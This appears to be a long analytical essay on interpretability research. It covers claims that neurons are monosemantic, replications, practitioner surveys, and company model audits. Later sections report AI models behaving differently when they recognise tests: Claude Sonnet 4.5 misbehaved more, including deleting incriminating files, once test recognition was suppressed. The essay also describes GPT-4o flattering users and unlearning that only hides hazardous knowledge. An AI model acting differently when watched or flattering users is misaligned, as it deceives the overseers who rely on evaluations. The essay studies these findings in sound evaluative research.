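Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He then made the kind of architectural changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular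 kinds of car. Having fewer neurons should have made superposition worse, so this is good evidence against superposition in these image models.

Cammarata also disputes the evidence from the circuit that first persuaded researchers that superposition occurs. He and Olah found it in 2019 in InceptionV1, which seemed to spread information about cars across neurons that detect dogs, from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. But the lack of other published examples is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, because researchers may not have searched for such circuits in the right way.

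Using modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron's activity has a positive and a negative side, called poles, which can have different meanings. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9²) would have one main job on each side.

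### Why 1.7% and 70% measure different things

The figures of 1.7% in 2023 and 70% in 2026 don't show how much more of GPT-2 XL researchers came to understand, because the 2023 score measured how well a description predicted activations, while the 2026 figure is a judgement about whether a neuron's activations have a common theme. Sampling error is small by comparison, since the margin of error for 70% of 500 neurons is only about four percentage points.

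A made-up example shows how far apart these can be. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to stories of other voyages. Suppose it reads 100 tokens. Its activation is 10 on five tokens about the Titanic, 5 on 30 tokens about other voyages, and 0 on the rest. Another neuron has an activation of 10 on five tokens about cats and five about cars, and 0 on the rest. If the guesses are high wherever the description applies and zero elsewhere, the scores are:

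| Neuron | Description | 2023 score | One main meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | "the Titanic" | 0.63 | Yes |
| Cats and cars | "cats" | 0.69 | No |
| Cats and cars | "cats or cars" | 1.00 | No |

The neuron with one main meaning scores below the 0.7 threshold, while the neuron with two meanings scores well above it if the description mentions both. So the 2023 study could have produced a low percentage even if every neuron in GPT-2 XL had a single meaning. Adding the Titanic neuron's weaker response to other voyages to its description would raise its score without changing the neuron.

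The 2026 percentage also depends, as Cammarata acknowledges, on how far into the weak activations he looks and what he counts as one thing, for instance whether related idioms in two languages belong together. In small samples where he looked more closely at strong activations, he judged that about 97% of the neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't consider a single score very important, and kept one only because early readers wanted a rough number.

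Scoring new descriptions of the GPT-2 XL neurons with the 2023 method, on the same passages, would make the two studies comparable. If the share of neurons scoring above 0.7 rose from 1.7% to, say, 40%, that would show progress in predicting neuron activations, even if people still disagreed about neurons that respond to both cats and cars.

### Goodfire's tests on one model

In November 2026, Goodfire published a test of this general kind on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata and four colleagues studied the model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

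Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A language model used a description to say whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
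- A language model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are much better evidence than a judgement that a neuron's examples have something in common. The replacement test is especially useful because it measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the model needs. However, it covers only strong activations, so it does not show how well the descriptions explain weaker ones.

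The 95% is less impressive, because random text makes the test easy. Most random passages have nothing to do with ships, for example, so they are easy to tell from a passage about the Titanic. False alarms would also be common in practice. Suppose a neuron fires on 1 passage in 1,000 and the language model is right about 95% of both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, it would flag 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires, along with 4,995 others. Only about 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

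The researchers also tested how much the model depends on weak activations, which are the hardest to describe. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that a researcher can concentrate on strong activations, though they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

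An average can hide rare but serious damage. If the loss was 2 per token, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. That could be a tiny change on every token, or a rise of 5.8 on one token in 100, where the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of its previous probability. A safety researcher would want to know which, because the behaviour she is looking for may be rare.

### Outside checks

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group writing as inneratom-ai, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

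The number of neurons still rose, because the larger models have so many more of them:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading the labels for a single token in the largest Gemma would take about 79 hours at one second per label. An AI agent could read them faster, and many of the neurons may be irrelevant to a given question, but the labels are still far from a short explanation.

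The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out neurons in a "shared expert" that processes every token. With those included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. It needed only 12% when the group ranked all the neurons together, so the omission doesn't overturn the result.

Another finding matters more for the claim that neurons are clean. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective, but only when the group measured them on the tokens that the router had sent to their expert. When the group instead sorted the tokens in two models with a standard clustering procedure, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't yet tested this on the model Goodfire used, whose router depends less on which word it receives.

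None of this tests the 90% figure. The group has announced a separate study of neuron labels for that purpose.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closer to a replication. Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic (Shone through its Fellows programme), studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model toward the word "John" in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote one of the Gospels. The two prompts have little in common apart from this effect on the output. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

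Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought, but it is a different claim, because a neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once.

They also found that researchers usually have to alter many neurons to make a model misstate a fact. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so they can still be interpreted. But researchers would have to examine them all together, because a label for one neuron would explain only a small part of how the model recalls the fact.

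### The objections

The essay's most enthusiastic reviews came mostly from people outside interpretability. thezvi quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who thought it might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. thezvi also quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling it "fine".

Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. Several of Cammarata's examples still looked polysemantic to him. His doubt partly reflects the old disagreement about what counts as one concept. A broad enough description will cover almost any pair of things, so a judge who looks for a common theme will tend to find one. The replacement test in the companion paper addresses that worry well for the neurons it covers, since an empty theme wouldn't help anyone guess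 the activations that the model needs.

Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and even more groups of three or more. Researchers wouldn't need to test every pair, because most neurons are inactive or unconnected in any given case, but they would still need a way to find the combinations that matter, which correct labels for single neurons don't provide.

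*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher verdicts. Christopher Potts said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Potts's criticism was fairer before the companion paper appeared. Hilton's 0.01% can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because labelling a component is only part of understanding how a network works. Someone could name every part of an engine without knowing why it stalls in cold weather. There is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a network people understand, so Hilton's figure is best read as a rough way of saying that they understand very little.

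### From labels to behaviour

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, a target that doesn't depend on counting neurons. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI.

In late 2026, the 2027 target looked far from being met. In AuditBench, even the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of searches, and that tool didn't use the model's internals. It is too early to judge the longer forecast, which ends between 2030 and 2035.

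Neuron labels may help with Amodei's target even if they are incomplete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages but usually worse than using classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced, though this requires access to the original model.

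The same study found that most of the unlearning methods it examined appeared to hide hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity rather than remove it, a problem that a test of the model's answers could miss. Examining neurons helped researchers see how this happened. In this case, they could use labels to learn something about what the model might do if somebody found a way around the training.

Predicting a model's behaviour in general is harder. The companion paper's agents predict a neuron's activity from a text, whereas predicting behaviour requires working from the activity of many neurons to what the model will write. It also requires knowing how attention heads move information between tokens, which neuron labels don't describe. And if a behaviour depends on ten neurons, each with an independent 90% chance of having a correct label, all ten labels will be correct only 35% of the time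 (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Cammarata expects the gaps to matter less as researchers explain more of the network. He compares the work to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each answer limits what the neighbouring ones can be. That is plausible because a wrong label should eventually conflict with what the connected neurons do. He also thinks that understanding the whole network may be easier than looking directly for something like deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. Studying a network's own mechanisms in this way might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls this idea "highly speculative".

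Researchers could test that idea by repeating the experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's odd reply. This time they would give Opus a label for every neuron and a map of the connections between them. If these improved its predictions no more than the earlier tools did, even a correct label for every neuron would not be enough.

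## Use outside interpretability research

People can use an interpretability result without having a label for every neuron. An engineer can debug a loan model with LIME, and someone designing a new kind of network can borrow an idea from a paper about circuits. Evidence of such use comes from citations, surveys of people who build models, and reports that AI companies publish about their own models.

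### Citations and a survey of language researchers

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured how much interpretability affects other research on language processing. They collected 185,384 papers, consisting of every paper from two leading conferences from 2018 to 2023 and the papers citing or cited by them. They also classified 556 of the papers by theme and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability.

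Interpretability does well on simple citation counts. A random interpretability paper from 2023 has a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the subfield, but much the same is true of other subfields.

But researchers may cite a paper as background even if it didn't influence their work. Mosbach and colleagues found that influential interpretability papers were cited most often as background. They also used an automatic measure of how strongly one paper influences another, and found that interpretability work had strongly influenced 22 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability. They concluded that the most successful models and datasets acknowledge interpretability findings but probably weren't driven by them.

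Orgad and colleagues cite this study as showing that the field's impact is "predominantly conceptual", meaning that most citations don't credit interpretability with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion from it. They found that over a third of the outside papers that drew heavily on the most-cited interpretability work proposed new methods, and they offer these papers as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability never improves models. The two readings are compatible, because a new method can start from a concept borrowed from interpretability.

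A bigger problem is that the study's category, "interpretability and analysis", includes any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language models behave or work inside. One of its examples of influence is a group of papers on reducing bias that cite datasets for measuring stereotypes. Researchers can build and use such a dataset without examining a model's internals. The citation counts are therefore weak evidence about the inner interpretability methods that Räuker and colleagues reviewed.

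In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents called interpretability research important. Most thought that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been possible without it, but slower. Among those who worked on other topics, 60% had got research ideas from it and 65% said it had changed their view of what models can do. Respondents rated it most useful for research on bias and reasoning, and least useful for engineering large language models, where 31% said it wasn't important.

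People who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for progress than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest this is because outsiders mostly read the famous papers, while specialists are familiar with the average ones too. Only one respondent from industry wasn't a researcher, so the survey can't show much about products.

### Engineers and the people their models affect

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanations, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Feature attribution was by far the most popular technique, and the people using explanations were usually engineers checking a model before release. The study lists eight examples from finance, insurance, healthcare and other fields. Engineers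 used the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. No explanation in the eight examples went to the person the model had judged, such as a refused applicant.

One reason was that organisations treated their experts' judgment as the truth, and the explanations often disagreed with it. Such a disagreement can help an engineer, because it may mean the model has picked up a false cue, but it would only confuse a customer. Some explanations also took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked revealing private data. Executives sometimes wanted explanations mainly to satisfy the company's published principles, which could make explainability a formality.

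Räuker and colleagues wanted the field to serve engineers debugging models, so this is a success by their standard. It falls short of the other hope of the 2010s, that explanations would let people understand decisions made about them. It is also limited to explanations of single predictions, and none of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed a method for explaining a whole model.

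For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people, most of them in industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. Practice had changed surprisingly little, and the most popular methods were SHAP (2017) and LIME (2016). One data scientist found such methods helpful for seeing why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim. But 11 of the 15 said their methods weren't sufficient for their goals, and industry experts called the usual ones infeasible for large language models.

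*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive answers from 34 researchers and practitioners, about three quarters of whom said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a method can help and still be insufficient. Both samples are small, and people who like explanations may be more willing to answer questions about them.

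The other answers in the 2026 survey are a reason to be careful with the word "helped":

| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 71% |
| Chose a method for its ease of use or documentation | 53% |
| Chose a method for its popularity | 47% |
| Chose a method for its rigorous research backing | 29% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 24% |
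| Ran a user study | 12% |

Among respondents, 59% gave trust as one of their goals. Someone who uses a false explanation to win a client's trust may never find out that it was false, because they don't have a bug fix that may fail and reveal the error. Only 9% mentioned complying with regulations, although European law had been one of the main arguments for this research.

The tools practitioners use are no longer the ones researchers study most. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It put 31% under concept-based explanations (a category that includes sparse autoencoders), 19% under mechanistic interpretability and 18% under feature attribution. Some gap is expected, because new methods take time to reach users. But surveys in which most people used SHAP or something like it provide little evidence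 about whether this newer research has been useful.

Even researchers who try to do useful work don't always convince their colleagues that it is useful. Orgad and colleagues report that at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, which asked for work that people could act on, at least one reviewer explicitly called the work insufficiently actionable in 21.8% of the submitted papers. The figure is hard to interpret. Papers at an ordinary conference would probably do worse, because these researchers had chosen a workshop about practical use. But a single reviewer's objection was enough for a paper to be counted. If every paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each would have needed to object to only about 8% of papers to produce that total (1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22).

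### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Methods that read or change activations need access to the model's internals. Companies usually keep these private for their best models, so the companies themselves are best placed to use such methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability.

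In this audit, misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% once researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Google DeepMind's account gets the numbers roughly right but makes the result look more general than it was.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model from partway through its later training, then looked for dictionary items that were more active in the final version when the model read tests of misbehaviour. Items for "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities" were among those that increased most. The model had also become more likely to write that it was probably being tested. The researchers collected ten dictionary items that might be involved and made four more directions from pairs of prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. They subtracted these directions, one at a time, while the model worked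 through invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave.

| | 100 tempting scenarios | 50 scenarios about sabotaging research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% misbehaved | 0% |
| The same, one direction subtracted | 0–9%, mostly 5% or less | up to a few percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model | about 11% | over 40% |

The 8% is the result for the most effective of the 14 directions on one set of scenarios. On another set, about financial crimes, subtracting the directions produced no misbehaviour. The worst result on the tempting scenarios was no worse than the ordinary behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some but not all of the new model's improvement. That seems fair, and it's weaker than the claim that the tests measured only the model's ability to recognise them.

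In the control, subtracting ten random dictionary items of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the model. Google DeepMind's worry that a direction might contain more than the recognition of tests still applies, and the steering may also have made the model reason less carefully. In an earlier version of the model, without any steering, Anthropic found that the activity of four of the items only weakly predicted which answers would be bad.

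To learn this without looking inside the model, the researchers could have thrown out every answer in which it mentions a test. On the tempting scenarios, that would have removed more than 80% of the answers, and the model might have recognised a test in the rest without saying so. In one scenario, it refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them after the researchers subtracted a direction for being tested. They could not have learned from the original answer that the refusal was sensitive to this direction. The autoencoder was less essential, because prompt pairs alone can produce such a direction.

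Anthropic also recommended making the scenarios more realistic, which would be another way to deal with the problem. The internal methods were useful mainly for showing that the existing tests needed improvement. They didn't establish how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use, because the scenarios were still invented and subtracting a direction made the model different from the one customers would get.

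### Activations in plain English

Anthropic kept using such methods in 2026. Its *System Card* (7 April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers what was then its most capable model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on that model, describes an autoencoder trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. The summary lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and reports that the researchers used gradients to find the features that most affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic used white-box probing again on Claude Opus 4.7.

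Labels like these sound more damning than they are. An item for strategic manipulation might be active because the model is planning to manipulate somebody, is reading an email from a manipulative manager, or has considered manipulation and decided against it. An investigator can use the item to find relevant passages in a long transcript, which may save a lot of time. She would still have to read the passage, and preferably subtract the direction and see what changes, before concluding that the model had done anything wrong.

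Anthropic also developed a way to get whole sentences instead of labels, the natural-language autoencoder. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, it consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

activation → description → rebuilt activation

Training rewards the pair for rebuilding an activation similar to the original. The method is attractive because a sentence can express how several things are related, while an ordinary autoencoder returns a list of separate items. When it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic used the descriptions to find cases in which the model seemed to think it was being tested but didn't say so.

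*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the descriptions indicated a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on them. The low figure for real conversations is reassuring, because a method that indicated tests indiscriminately would have flagged more of them. But the benchmark and the conversations differ in many other ways, so real programming requests in the benchmark's format would make a fairer comparison.

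A description can also contain invented details, because the training score measures only how well the second model rebuilds the activation. If the model is reading about a bridge in Lisbon, a description that mentions a bridge in San Francisco can still score well, as long as the second model rebuilds the activation well from it. A reader couldn't tell from the description which details came from the activation and which the first model made up.

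In this example, an investigator could catch the mistake by reading the prompt. That's much harder when the description mentions something that appears nowhere in the text, such as an unspoken suspicion of being tested, and she most wants to believe descriptions of this kind. She can then check the description separately by steering the model or changing the prompt. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the descriptions hardly ever connected an odd behaviour to its cause, which is another reason to treat them as leads.

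### Monitors, radiologists and chess players

A probe is much simpler than any of this, and running one on every answer takes little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. Orgad and colleagues describe research in which a model's internal signals predict when it will be wrong. A product could use this prediction to decide whether to give the user the model's answer or pass the question to a more expensive model.

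Suppose that a small model costs 1 unit per question and a large one costs 20. The small model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A monitor passes on 25 of them, including 15 of the 20 mistakes. The total cost is

100 × 1 + 25 × 20 = 600 units

instead of the 2,000 it would cost to use the large model every time. Five of the small model's mistakes get through, as well as any that the large model makes.

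Orgad and colleagues cite a study in which routing queries by uncertainty cut costs by up to 98% while matching GPT-4's performance. That result supports routing in general, whatever method estimates the uncertainty. A developer would have to compare a probe with simpler 
alternatives before crediting it, such as asking the small model how sure it is or training a classifier on its answers. Probes have a reasonable chance of winning, since they slightly outscored prompting at detecting concepts in AxBench. But a monitor would be harder to judge in a live product than in a benchmark, because nobody has a list of the right answers and the mistakes it misses are easy to overlook.

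Orgad and colleagues describe a system that extracts clinical data and, they say, lets radiologists use AI confidently while keeping oversight of it. The system combines GPT-4 with older, rule-based programs. The rules are readable by design and may account for much of the radiologists' confidence, so that confidence doesn't show that anyone could explain GPT-4. The example is closer to what Rudin recommended than to a success for post hoc explanation.

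The study of AlphaZero is a better case of people learning from a network's internals. Schut and colleagues found chess concepts by looking for directions in the program's activations, then taught the concepts to grandmasters. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so people can plausibly learn from it. Players can test what they have learned on positions they haven't seen, so researchers don't have to rely, as they usually do, on how convincing an explanation sounds.

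Strong players can learn from a stronger player's games without knowing anything about its activations. To find out how much the directions contributed, researchers would need a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's best moves in positions chosen some other way. If the original group improved more, the extra improvement would be due to the search for concepts.

There is less evidence from other sciences. Orgad and colleagues mention proposals for checking scientific models so that people can trust their predictions, but describe these proposals as specific and not yet tested.

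### Potts's list of improvements

Christopher Potts, who later criticised Cammarata's essay, defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) against several complaints, including that it hasn't led to better models. He considers that last complaint unfair and gives examples of improvements. In each, it is hard to tell whether engineers would have made the same improvement without the interpretability step.

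Potts's oldest example is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed an attribution method and used it to find an image classifier that beat the existing ones on ImageNet. The method may well have guided their search, but it probably wasn't necessary. Accuracy on ImageNet is easy to measure, so a team can try many designs and keep the best, which is how engineers find most improvements. The method's contribution would then be the number of failed attempts it avoided, which Potts doesn't estimate.

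Induction heads are a more persuasive example. These attention heads continue repeated patterns such as "ABABA", and researchers connected them with a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. State-space models, which compete with the transformer design used in GPT-2, traditionally lacked such a mechanism. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to two better state-space models, H3 and BASED, and Orgad and colleagues think it directly influenced a third, Mamba.

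Here, researchers studying one kind of network identified a specific ability that another kind lacked. The work on circuits gave designers a reason to think that this ability mattered, out of the many they could have compared. Somebody could have noticed the weakness without that work, by giving both models repeated patterns and comparing their answers. So interpretability was probably not indispensable, but it plausibly saved months or years of less directed searching.

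Potts also mentions register tokens, which are extra tokens that contain no part of the image and improve vision transformers. Looking at internal activity is a natural way to discover that a network needs them, since researchers wouldn't infer this from a low accuracy score. His other example, that causal abstraction has improved the steering of language models, is less impressive. Steering already works on a model's internals, so it is unsurprising that knowing about them helps, and prompting still steered models better in AxBench.

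His most general argument is that every major innovation came from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts informal analysis, based on intuition and trying things out, as interpretability too. By that definition, an engineer who reads a model's mistakes and changes the training data is doing interpretability research. This breadth makes the argument almost impossible to reject, but it also means the argument doesn't support any particular method. A critic of sparse autoencoders could accept it without changing her mind, just as she could accept the broad category that Mosbach and colleagues used.

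A list of successes proves that interpretability can lead to improvements. Like Bau's story about Galileo, it can't show how often that happens, or whether the same researchers would have achieved more by doing something else. The same goes for audits in which a company applies its own tools to its own model. The company can report its results honestly and use careful controls, as Anthropic did in its experiment with random directions, and still not show what a team without those tools would have found. Having two teams audit the same model, one with access to its internals and one without, could help answer that. When Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison with an AI auditor, the best tools were the ones that didn't look inside the model.

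An easier alternative would be for researchers to write down what they plan to try before they look at a model's internals, then record what they change afterwards. This would provide evidence that the explanation had changed a decision, which readers now mostly have to take on trust, though it wouldn't prove that the new plan was better.

On safety, Potts concedes more to the critics. He discusses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour and found the causes through informal analysis, and OpenAI changed the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a set of activations at any stage. Potts wrote that he still had no success story.

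Anthropic published the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the following month. It comes closer to what he was looking for, because the internal methods revealed a problem that might have misled people about the model's safety. However, the problem was in the tests, and the audit identified it but did not provide a fix.

If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely, at least in the near term, on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects such testing to become less dependable as models are used for more important work. Testing is already less dependable when a model writes in four out of five answers that it is probably being tested.
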